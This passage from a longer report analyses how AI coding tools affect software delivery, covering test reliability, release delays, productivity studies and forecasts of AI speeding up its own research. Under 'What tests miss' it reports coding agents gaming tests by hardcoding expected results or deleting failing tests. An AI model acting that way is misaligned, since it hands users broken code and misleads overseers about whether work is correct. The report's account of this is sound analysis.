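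Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to get back to a passing run, 13% longer than the year before. For a team that merges five changes a day, a fall in the success rate from 90% to 70% means 1.5 failures a day instead of 0.5. CircleCI estimates that this drop wastes an extra 250 hours a year. That assumes each failure loses an hour of work, which is too much if developers can do something else in the meantime.

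By March 2026 the success rate had recovered to 76.7%, still below its mid-80s level in 2023 and 2024. The number of runs on separate branches was 8% higher than a year before, and the number on the main branch was flat. Some of the recovery may be due to a change in CircleCI's rules for which pipelines to include. Still, the newer data are not evidence that the growth of AI-written code was making failures steadily more common.

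The same report compares teams by the number of runs on other branches for each run on the main branch. The median is 3.9, while the 20 organisations with the most activity on the main branch average 1.3. CircleCI takes this as a sign that they waste fewer attempts. But about a third of those organisations' pipelines are triggered by something other than a code submission, such as a schedule or a release. If many of these run on the main branch, they lower the ratio even if developers need just as many attempts.

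Few companies yet run AI inside the pipeline that builds and tests their software. Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) reports a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In the survey, 48.8% of organisations used AI for some task connected with continuous integration or delivery, but only 8% ran it as a step within a build or test. Most of those using AI did so outside the pipeline, for example to write tests or work out why a build had failed.

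### What tests miss

Even a fast, reliable test suite checks only the cases that someone thought of. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* describes a checkout whose tests run every line of code but never check the amount charged to a customer paying in a second currency. That customer could still be charged the wrong amount despite 100% test coverage. The tests for the shop's date filter had the same weakness, because they included no order placed just before midnight.

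An agent that works until the tests pass makes such gaps more dangerous. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes anyway. If correct programs always pass and the agent keeps trying until something does, the chance that the result is wrong is

(1 − a)f / (a + (1 − a)f)

If 5% of wrong programs pass the tests (f = 5%) and an agent retries until a program passes, an agent that is right half the time delivers a wrong program in 5% of cases. That share rises to 31% when only one attempt in ten is correct, and to 83% when one in a hundred is. This happens even if the agent doesn't cheat, because retrying selects whatever passes the tests, and on a hard enough task most of what passes is wrong.

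Agents can also exploit the tests directly. If ten tests search for particular months and compare the results with fixed lists of orders, a program that stores those ten lists will pass them all without being able to filter anything. An agent with permission to edit the tests could delete the ones that fail. Bhati reports that agents took shortcuts like these in 13.8% of the runs of SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks. No system in the initial study solved more than 30% of the tasks on the first attempt, and this difficulty probably made shortcuts more common than in everyday work.

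Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that a leading model had not consistently solved. It found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 82 of them (59.4%), about a sixth of the whole set. An agent at a company with such tests might have to make correct code worse to get it merged.

Having the agent write more tests doesn't reliably help. Chen and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Bhati, found that agents wrote tests about as often on problems they failed to solve as on those they solved. Many of the tests only displayed what the program did, without checking whether it was right. Telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the results.

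Tests that the agent can neither see nor change protect better, especially if they come from someone who interpreted the request independently. A company can also run the new program on randomly generated inputs and check that general rules hold, for example that narrowing the date range never adds an order to the results. These methods lower f. By the formula, if f is 0.5%, the agent that is right one time in ten delivers a wrong program in 4% of cases instead of 31%.

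### Proof instead of tests

A mathematical proof can bring f close to zero. In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification, such as "the filter returns an order if and only if its payment date, in the customer's time zone, falls within the chosen range". A proof then shows that the program meets the specification for every possible order, including those nobody thought to test. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step.

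Proving software correct by hand has been extremely labor-intensive. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, whose proof was completed in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into reusable tools and methods. Excluding those nine, the rate was about 800 lines per person per year. The proof also relied on assumptions, including that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

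Proof suits AI because the checker rejects wrong attempts automatically. An agent can fail a thousand times and use only machine time, and if it succeeds once, nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked this way in mathematics, producing machine-checked solutions to three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Contest problems are short, though, and people had translated these into formal language beforehand. A proof about a large program has to account for thousands of details in the code, and it may need repair whenever the code changes. AI has made the labour of writing proofs look much less like a permanent obstacle, but it is harder to say how far it has reduced that labour for ordinary business software.

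The specification remains a weak point. If an agent writes both the specification and the proof, it might prove only that every order on the page is a real order, which is also true of a filter that always shows an empty page. Someone who knows what the staff need has to check the specification. This can still be much less work than checking the code, because the rule for the date filter fits in one sentence and the code is longer. For the page layout, or for choosing which customers deserve vouchers, a specification may be as hard to write as the program.

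Proof also covers little of what happens outside the program. A courier's computer might send dates in an unexpected format, or ten times the usual number of customers might arrive in one morning. To find such problems, a company has to run the software in close to real conditions.

### After the merge

At many companies, a merged change waits longer for release than it did for tests. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report*, based on 8.1 million pull requests, rates a wait of under 16 hours before deployment as elite and one of over 277 hours (about eleven and a half days) as a problem. DORA's survey measures the time from committing a change to its use by customers, which includes review. In that survey, 24% of respondents reported less than a day, 32% between a day and a week, and 44% more than a week.

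Much of this waiting is habit, like the shop's Tuesday release, but some companies wait on purpose. In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of its users and watches for errors before extending it to 10% and finally to everyone. An error caught at the first stage affects only users in that first group.

The length of each stage depends on how many people use the software. Suppose a fault spoils one order in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company has to observe about 30,000 orders. A shop with 2,000 orders a day would need 15 days even if all its customers had the new version, and 150 days if a tenth of them did. A company with 100 million orders a day would need 43 minutes if 1% of its orders went through the new version. Large companies can therefore release faster and more safely than small ones, and a better programmer changes that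 only by leaving fewer faults to find.

Better tools can replace some of the observation. In minutes, the shop could run the new version on a copy of last year's orders and compare its results with the old version's. It could also simulate a busy day. But a program that slowly fills its memory may take a week to crash, and customers may use a new feature in ways that don't appear in last year's orders.

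Testing hardware adds physical waits. Suppose a pump and its control software have to run for 1,000 hours, or 42 days. A hundred pumps running at once reach a combined 1,000 hours in ten hours, which is good for finding random faults but can't reveal wear that only appears after a single pump has run for weeks. Engineers sometimes speed up wear with heat or heavier loads, but then they need evidence that the part fails in the same way as in normal use. Simulation can find many software faults earlier and more cheaply, so that fewer of these trials fail and have to restart.

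In regulated fields, companies must also satisfy outside reviewers. Under the industry standard DO-178C, developers of the most critical aircraft software must provide evidence linking each requirement to the code and its tests, and someone other than the author must verify much of it. An AI could prepare these records quickly, but aviation authorities would have to decide whether a second AI counts as an independent verifier.

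The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide within 90 days whether a new medical device is similar enough to one already on sale, not counting days spent waiting for the maker's answers. If the programming took 20 days and the review 90, instant programming would make the whole process only 1.22 times as fast. But small changes often don't need a new review. Since 2022, US law has also let the agency approve a plan for future changes, so the maker can release updates that follow the plan without applying again.

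### AI use, speed and stability

DORA's annual survey is the main attempt to measure how AI use relates to software delivery as a whole. It measures throughput and instability separately. Throughput combines the time from commit to release, the frequency of releases and the time needed to recover from a failed release. Instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned and made in response to an incident.

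In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, heavier AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. Both measures of instability are shares of all releases, so the increase means that each release was more likely to cause problems, not merely that people released more often.

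DORA's survey can't establish that AI was the cause. Respondents described their own AI use and their teams' performance, and DORA's measure of adoption includes how much they trusted AI's output. People who trust that output too readily may check it less, or they may work at companies that were already careless. 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, so the results mostly concern chat and code completion in mid-2025.

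Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. If he is right, instability should fall as companies improve their testing. The survey gives this some support by showing that teams can be both fast and reliable. Nearly 40% of respondents belonged to groups that combined above-average throughput with low instability.

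The more recent figures are mixed. According to Entrepreneur, Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, found that the chance of an incident per merged change more than tripled over two years across about 22,000 developers. TechRadar's *AI has slashed coding time in 2026, but it’s sacrificed software stability* (2026) describes a survey in which 45% of those who used AI coding tools several times a day released at least daily, compared with 15% of occasional users. But 69% of very frequent users said their teams regularly had deployment problems with AI-written code. The article is by an employee of Harness, which sells delivery tools. However, reverts fell slightly at the company that doubled its pull requests, and CircleCI's success rates improved in early 2026. AI use has probably made releases less stable at many companies, but the evidence doesn't support a single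 figure for how much.

DORA's June 2026 guide to calculating the return on AI warns that productivity often dips at first, partly because testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers write code much faster, as described in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). The guide advises companies to expand their capacity for both in advance.

### Which delays can shrink

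Expanding them mostly takes money and programming, and a capable AI makes the programming cheaper. Delays that come from outside the company are harder to reduce.

| Delay | What shortens it | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Builds and tests | more machines, running fewer tests per change | the longest test that can't be split |
| Random test failures | repairing the tests | faults that are themselves intermittent |
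| Merge queue | batches, a codebase with more separate parts | changes that really do affect each other |
| Scheduled releases | automatic checks, an easy way to undo a release | users who need notice or training |
| Watching for rare faults | replaying old data, more users | how often the rare event happens |
| Hardware trials | more test machines, simulation | wear, weather and other physical processes |
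| Regulatory approval | complete evidence, plans approved in advance | the law and the regulator's capacity |

The first four rows describe nearly all the delay at the online shop. With enough tests, the shop could release the date filter within the hour instead of waiting for Tuesday. If the filter lost orders, the developer could undo the release in minutes, with only a small inconvenience to the support staff.

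A pacemaker's software mostly meets the last three. Its maker can't undo harm to a patient, so it has to find faults beforehand, and some of the evidence takes a fixed time to collect, such as how long a battery takes to wear out. Regulators could still shorten approval by hiring more examiners or accepting proofs in place of some tests, and legislators could change what the law requires, but the programmer and the company can't make those changes themselves.

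## From more code to more software in use

If design, review, testing and release limit the gain from faster coding, people who adopt AI should produce much more code but only a little more finished software. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern among individual developers on GitHub, and Chen and Stratton found it in the records of over 700 companies. It is less clear how much of the pattern comes from bottlenecks and how much from the way the studies count software.

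### Three generations of tools on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI tools. The tools spanned three generations: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches and approves changes, and autonomous agents that take a task and open a pull request on their own.

The researchers used Microsoft's records to find when people had started using GitHub Copilot. For other tools, they searched public projects for traces, such as a CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code reads when it starts. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. They then compared how much each person's weekly output had changed between the 11 weeks before adoption and the period 21 to 30 weeks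 after it.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

"Projects" are the codebases a developer contributed to in a week. In rounded figures, commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three generations of tools, while projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%.

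The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair because the 30% includes only the first two generations. It leaves out autonomous agents, since they can't release software themselves and the researchers couldn't isolate their effect on releases. The first two generations raised commits by 145%, still nearly five times the gain in releases.

The percentages also give every developer equal weight. Someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, made 217% more commits, while the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7, made 62% more. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a rise in total commits of about 70%, compared with the average of 109%.

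### Did the tools cause the increase?

Developers chose when to adopt AI tools, and they may try a new tool just as they start a busy project. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Activity jumped when people adopted either product, but soon declined. GitHub Pro had no clear lasting effect, while Docker users settled at 23% more commits. Even if all of that 23% came from people adopting Docker at busy times, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents would remain.

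The timing of the gains is further evidence that AI caused them. Among people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits was fairly stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose tool's model hadn't changed, showed no such rise. Total activity on GitHub also rose above its earlier trend from early 2025, which self-selection by adopters can't explain. Merged pull requests increased more than new projects.

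The researchers also cite the randomised trials by Cui and colleagues as support for their autocomplete estimate. This support is weak because the trials measured pull requests, and their estimate of a 26% increase was imprecise. In the GitHub study, pull requests rose by only 11%.

The effect on releases is less certain than the effect on commits. Claude Code adopters had 29% more releases, but the gain was close to zero for Codex and for Copilot's interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether such differences come from the tools or from the people who chose them.

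### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Given θ and σ, the pass-through formula gives the gain at each step from the gain at the step before. To estimate these two parameters, Demirer and colleagues used only the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, while agents also help with later steps. They took the 228% rise in lines as given, assumed that θ and σ were the same at all five later steps, and searched for the pair of values that best reproduced the observed gains.

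The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. That makes ρ equal to −3, so a step that receives G times as much as before produces

[0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

times as much. Starting from 3.28 times as many lines, the formula gives the following gains.

| | Observed | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

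An elasticity this low means each step needs the earlier output and further human effort in nearly fixed proportions. Even unlimited lines of code would raise the number of files by only 59%. Unlimited code would raise releases, the last step, by 9.4%, hardly more than the 9.1% that the formula gives for autocomplete. If the model is right, autocomplete had already delivered almost all the gain in releases that writing code faster could bring, and any larger gain has to come from tools that help with later steps.

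Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%, from which the formula predicts 58% more files and 9% more releases. The observed gains were larger, at 187% and 20%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that agents help directly with later steps, which is plausible because agents edit many files at once and help prepare changes for review. But the gains would also exceed the prediction if σ were higher than 0.25 and more of the extra code reached the later steps.

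The estimate of σ depends heavily on the number of lines, which is the easiest of these measures to inflate. Suppose autocomplete produced only 80% more useful code and the rest of the 228% increase was padding. Then σ = 1 with θ = 0.7 fits about as well, giving gains of 51%, 33%, 22%, 15% and 10%. At σ = 1 the gain has no ceiling, so a different line count could remove the ceiling, which is the model's most important prediction.

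The line count is questionable because autocomplete users changed an average of over 42,000 lines a week even before they adopted the tool. That is far more than anyone could write by hand, so the count presumably includes generated files and copied libraries. The researchers argue that padding can't explain the autocomplete results, because developers accept or reject each suggestion, but a developer can accept a longer version than she would have written. The researchers also call their model "highly stylized" and don't claim to have identified the real production function. The evidence that gains shrink from commits to releases is much stronger than the evidence for the value 0.25.

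### What a count of releases misses

Longer code can't directly inflate the number of commits or releases. Developers could still inflate the number of commits by splitting their work into smaller ones, but Demirer and colleagues found that lines per commit didn't fall. They did not test whether each release contained more than before.

This gap is serious because of how their measure works. For each developer and week, it counts how many of the projects she had worked on in the last twelve weeks made a release that week. A project counts once, however many releases it makes that week and whatever they contain. If the online shop published its Tuesday releases on GitHub and AI let it put forty features in each instead of one, the count would stay the same.

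The measure can also overstate a developer's contribution, because someone who contributes to more projects gets credit for those projects' releases even if her own changes made no difference to them. Because the study calculates percentage changes, it could include only people whose projects had made a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, that left 2,800 of about 17,300 adopters and excluded anyone AI had helped to make a first release.

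Delay could also explain part of the gap. The gain in releases built up gradually over the 30 weeks after adoption, as one would expect if finished code takes time to reach users. Thirty weeks is long enough for many small open-source projects to release new code, but not for a product with one major version a year.

The researchers used GitHub's internal data for November 2025 to partly test whether public projects are representative. Their method had found 24% of the people who used autonomous agents and captured 73% of that group's use. The public record therefore gives a fairly full picture of the adopters it includes, but little information about the other 76%, many of whom may work on private company code.

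### Finished features at 700 companies

Chen and Stratton's study covers that kind of code. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams, and include 300 million events, such as commits and pull requests, from 2021 to March 2026. The data also include records from the systems companies use to track their work, such as Jira, where an "issue" is usually a single task and an "epic" is a larger feature. Counting issues and epics avoids the problem with counting releases, because forty features count as forty even if they all go out in one release.

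TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes how Chen and Stratton combined direct records of AI use with GitHub activity to find when each company introduced code-completion assistants and when it introduced agents. They then compared the change at companies that had just adopted a tool with the change at companies that adopted it at other times. This difference-in-differences method removes the effects of lasting differences between companies and of trends that affect all of them, but not the effect of, say, a reorganisation that a company began in the same month it introduced agents.

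The table combines figures from TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

| Measure | Change after companies adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% more |
| Commits | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more |
| Issues and epics closed | no significant change |
| Time from pull request to merge | 49% longer (10.48 days instead of 7.03) |
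| Comments per pull request | 35% more |
| Share of employees who review code | 14% higher |

Reviewers also asked for changes to nearly twice the share of pull requests. The increase in code is far smaller than in the GitHub study, but the two results are compatible. Chen and Stratton measured the output of whole companies, including people who rarely used an agent, while the GitHub study averaged the percentage gains of individual adopters, many of whom had written little code before.

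Chen and Stratton conclude that code review has become the bottleneck. Slower review probably matters, but it can't by itself explain why the number of finished features stayed flat. If 23% more pull requests arrive and each stays open 49% longer, about 1.8 times as many are open at once. But once the queue stops growing, 23% more pull requests leave it each month, only three and a half days later than before. For the number of finished features to stay flat, reviewers must reject a larger share of pull requests, each feature must take more of them, or the extra work must go into things that nobody tracks as a feature.

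The doubling of requests for changes suggests that some of the extra code repairs earlier code. Jellyfish, commenting on a preliminary version of the study, offers the more favourable explanations that teams may spend the time they save on testing and cleaning up old code, and that cautious companies may give AI low-risk maintenance instead of new features. This work is useful but would add few features. Jellyfish also says its earlier research found 18% more code in pull requests written with AI.

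Features might also have become larger. Chen and Stratton tested this and found no change in the size or complexity of issues and epics, according to UA.News. This makes it less likely that features grew. But if teams judge size by expected effort, a bigger feature that AI makes easy could get the same rating as a smaller one did before.

A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a small gain. Companies vary a great deal in how many issues they close, so the study could easily have missed an increase of a few per cent. But if finished features had risen by the same 23% as pull requests, a study of this size would have had a good chance of detecting it.

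The two studies have different weaknesses. Public projects often lack the customers and deadlines that companies have. One study can't measure how much a release contains, while the other counts features directly. Since the gain shrinks in both, a fault in a single measure is unlikely to fully explain the shrinkage.

### More apps for the same users

Software has no value to users until they find and use it. Demirer and colleagues therefore also counted each month's new apps in four marketplaces and added up the ratings or downloads those apps received in their first three months. They left out large platform companies such as Apple and Google, whose apps often come preinstalled.

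| Marketplace | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, spring 2026 | Total early use of new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | flat |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | falling, as before 2025 |

The timing fits AI best on the Apple App Store, where the rise began in 2025 and steepened in 2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps had been falling since 2020 and has recovered modestly. Growth on the Chrome store began in 2024, before agents were common. The fourth marketplace, SourceForge, which distributes desktop software, showed no acceleration. Developers may also have made some of the new apps because customers wanted AI features, whether or not coding had become easier.

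A growing share of new apps had almost no users. On the Apple App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. On the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues reasonably conclude that AI hasn't yet produced a wave of new hits or many small apps with a large combined audience, since either would have raised total use. They also rule out a third benefit, people switching to new apps that suit them better, because more of the new apps failed to find even a small audience.

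That conclusion goes too far, because the number of new apps was rising. If new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may well have found a better app among the extra ones without using more apps in total.

The flat total could mean that the additional apps are worse, for example because their makers tested and polished them less. It could also mean that users' attention is limited. If people try a fixed number of new apps each month, doubling the supply halves the average audience even if every app is as good as before. The researchers say they can't distinguish these explanations with their data. Ratings and downloads also don't measure how much an app is worth to its users.

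An AI that tests and polishes its work would reduce the number of poor apps, but it would not give phone owners more free time to use the good ones. Better search and recommendations could help them find software that suits them. Even then, total downloads might not rise, and the benefit would come from good apps replacing worse ones.

App stores also leave out much of the software that businesses depend on. The shop's date filter would never appear in one, because only its support staff need it. Their attention is limited too, and if the shop gave them ten new filters, they might ignore eight. But they had asked for the date filter and used it as soon as it arrived. Requested software is therefore less likely to go unused than an app launched in the hope of finding buyers.

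### Is the gap closing?

Demirer and colleagues expect more of the gain to reach users as AI tools take on later steps. Their figures give this some support, since autocomplete raised releases by 10% and interactive agents raised them by 20%. But the gain in commits tripled from autocomplete to agents while the gain in releases only doubled, so the gap between the two gains widened.

The company data don't show the gap closing either. By March 2026, 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's study used AI for some code review, but AI agents wrote only 23.3% of the review comments. The share of employees who reviewed code had risen by 14%, less than the 23% increase in pull requests. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), Chen and Stratton think much of the bottleneck could disappear if AI wrote better code that needed less review,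 but they found no sign of this in their data. Many of the companies were new to agents and still working out when to use them.

In a small trial, Jellyfish turned on AI code review for 18 of its engineers and reports that they more than doubled their number of pull requests without writing more code. If so, the average pull request must have shrunk to less than half its earlier size. Smaller changes are easier to review and safer to release, but the doubling doesn't mean that customers received twice as much.

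Companies with the strongest tools still have bottlenecks. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that she named verification, code review and security as the new constraints. Her team may still deliver much more than before if these steps take less time than coding used to.

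Some of the remedy depends on managers. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and move people to merging, releasing and maintaining software. The pass-through formula doesn't account for these changes, so a company that made them could gain more than the formula predicts, even with the same AI.

The GitHub and company records end in March 2026 and the app store records in May, and the GitHub study includes only people who had adopted their tools by December 2025. Claude Code's early users increased their output sharply within weeks of a single new model's release, so the spring figures may already understate what developers produce with newer models. Later data would show the gap closing only if finished features or their use grew faster than code.

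## How much faster coding speeds up AI research

When AI speeds up AI research, it can lead to a better AI system, which may then speed up the next round of research. Forecasters care how strong this feedback is because it could bring much more capable systems years earlier than past trends suggest. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which argues that the first systems able to do all the work of AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with no extra computing power.

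Coding is only part of AI research. A researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, then writes code to test it. She trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares them. If the change helps, the company may use it in its next large training run, which can take months. The small trials use experiment compute, the processor time available to researchers for testing ideas.

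Many forecasts start from an imagined system much faster than any current one. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The system doesn't need to be good at choosing which experiments to run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to imagine a system that does research, with 30 copies per researcher, each working at 30 times human speed.

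Thirty copies of an AI, each working at 30 times human speed, can do up to 900 times as much work as one person. The researchers Forethought interviewed thought AI progress might become only 2 to 20 times as fast, though they were very unsure of that estimate. They expected the time needed to run experiments to limit the speedup.

### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July 2026 METR published a note by Thomas Kwa, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, on what this implies about their research. The note's simplest formula is

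research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of a researcher's time that went to coding before AI. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^β.

| Coding's share of the time | Kwa's formula | Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 1.78 |

Amdahl's law implies a smaller gain because it assumes that every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Under that assumption, if coding takes 30% of a researcher's time, even instant coding would raise their code output to at most 1.43 times its current level. If Anthropic's staff really produce eight times as much code, they must be using more code per project.

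Kwa's formula assumes that this extra code is useful. For example, a researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to test. In economists' terms, the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. The exact value again matters little, since with a coding share of 30%, the gain stays between 1.78 and 1.87 for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2.

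The coding share matters much more, and Kwa's 50% is only roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also made other work 1.3 times as productive, his result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

The biggest doubt is whether eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In METR's first trial, developers added more lines to finish a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83 times as many, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allows for both, he gets gains of 1.84 to 2.08.

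Kwa doubts that padding explains much of the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, and Kwa hears that newer models aren't much wordier. But he accepts that researchers who no longer read their code may let it bloat. He has also seen colleagues at METR generate code they would never have written by hand, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

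Kwa settles on a coding gain of about 2.5-fold for researchers at Anthropic. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in code could be nearer 2.5-fold than eightfold, because some of the code is padding and some has very little value. By Kwa's formula, a 2.5-fold gain would make researchers 1.58 times as productive with a coding share of 50%, and 1.32 times as productive with a share of 30%.

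A more productive researcher doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because she still needs experiment compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed-up in research = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of 1.77, and making them 1.87 times as productive speeds it up by a factor of 1.41. Researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research.

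These exponents are guesses, and labour's may be too high. If a company divides its research spending sensibly between staff and compute, the exponent for each should equal its share of the cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. A labour exponent of a third would reduce the 2.83 to 1.41.

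### Experiment compute as a limit

If the compute available for experiments can't grow, it may limit the pace of research however good the researchers are, because they still have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Better planning can make some experiments unnecessary, but as the easy ideas run out, each new idea takes more experiments to find.

The height of the cap depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. The table shows how much faster research becomes as labour increases, with compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

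| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no limit |

A thousandfold increase is more plausible than it looks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands of people.

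Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has argued for a low cap, citing an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. On that basis, Epoch expected any acceleration from software alone to fade before AI had become ten times as efficient.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. Their data cover 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in that time. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and staff are probably easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee.

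Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ, counting experiments close in size to the largest training runs instead of raw compute. Researchers may need experiments that large because an experiment on a tiny model may not show what will work in a huge one. The largest runs have grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. This time, their estimate of σ was about zero. If that is right, no amount of extra labour would help without more experiments.

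In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI that improves itself on fixed hardware could accelerate without limit if σ is above 1 and new ideas don't become too hard to find. If σ is below 1, it could do so only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that research by a constant human staff would also have accelerated without limit, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Their data can't show which version is right. They had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, σ wouldn't be affected, but it would be if the true ratio changed over the decade. The second version is more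 vulnerable to this error, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that estimates from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them better or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

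Experiments can also be made to need less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same processors. AI researchers could also stop failed experiments early, catch bugs before a run starts, and work on improvements that need little compute, such as the software that lets a model use tools. Davidson thinks research can speed up if just one of these approaches works well, whereas the formula assumes that research stops when any input runs short.

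He answers the argument about large experiments by pointing out that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. That number fell because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI processors. This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but it doesn't show that small experiments are enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which AI training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements only help in large models, small experiments will miss some of them, and fixed compute will limit the value of the rest.

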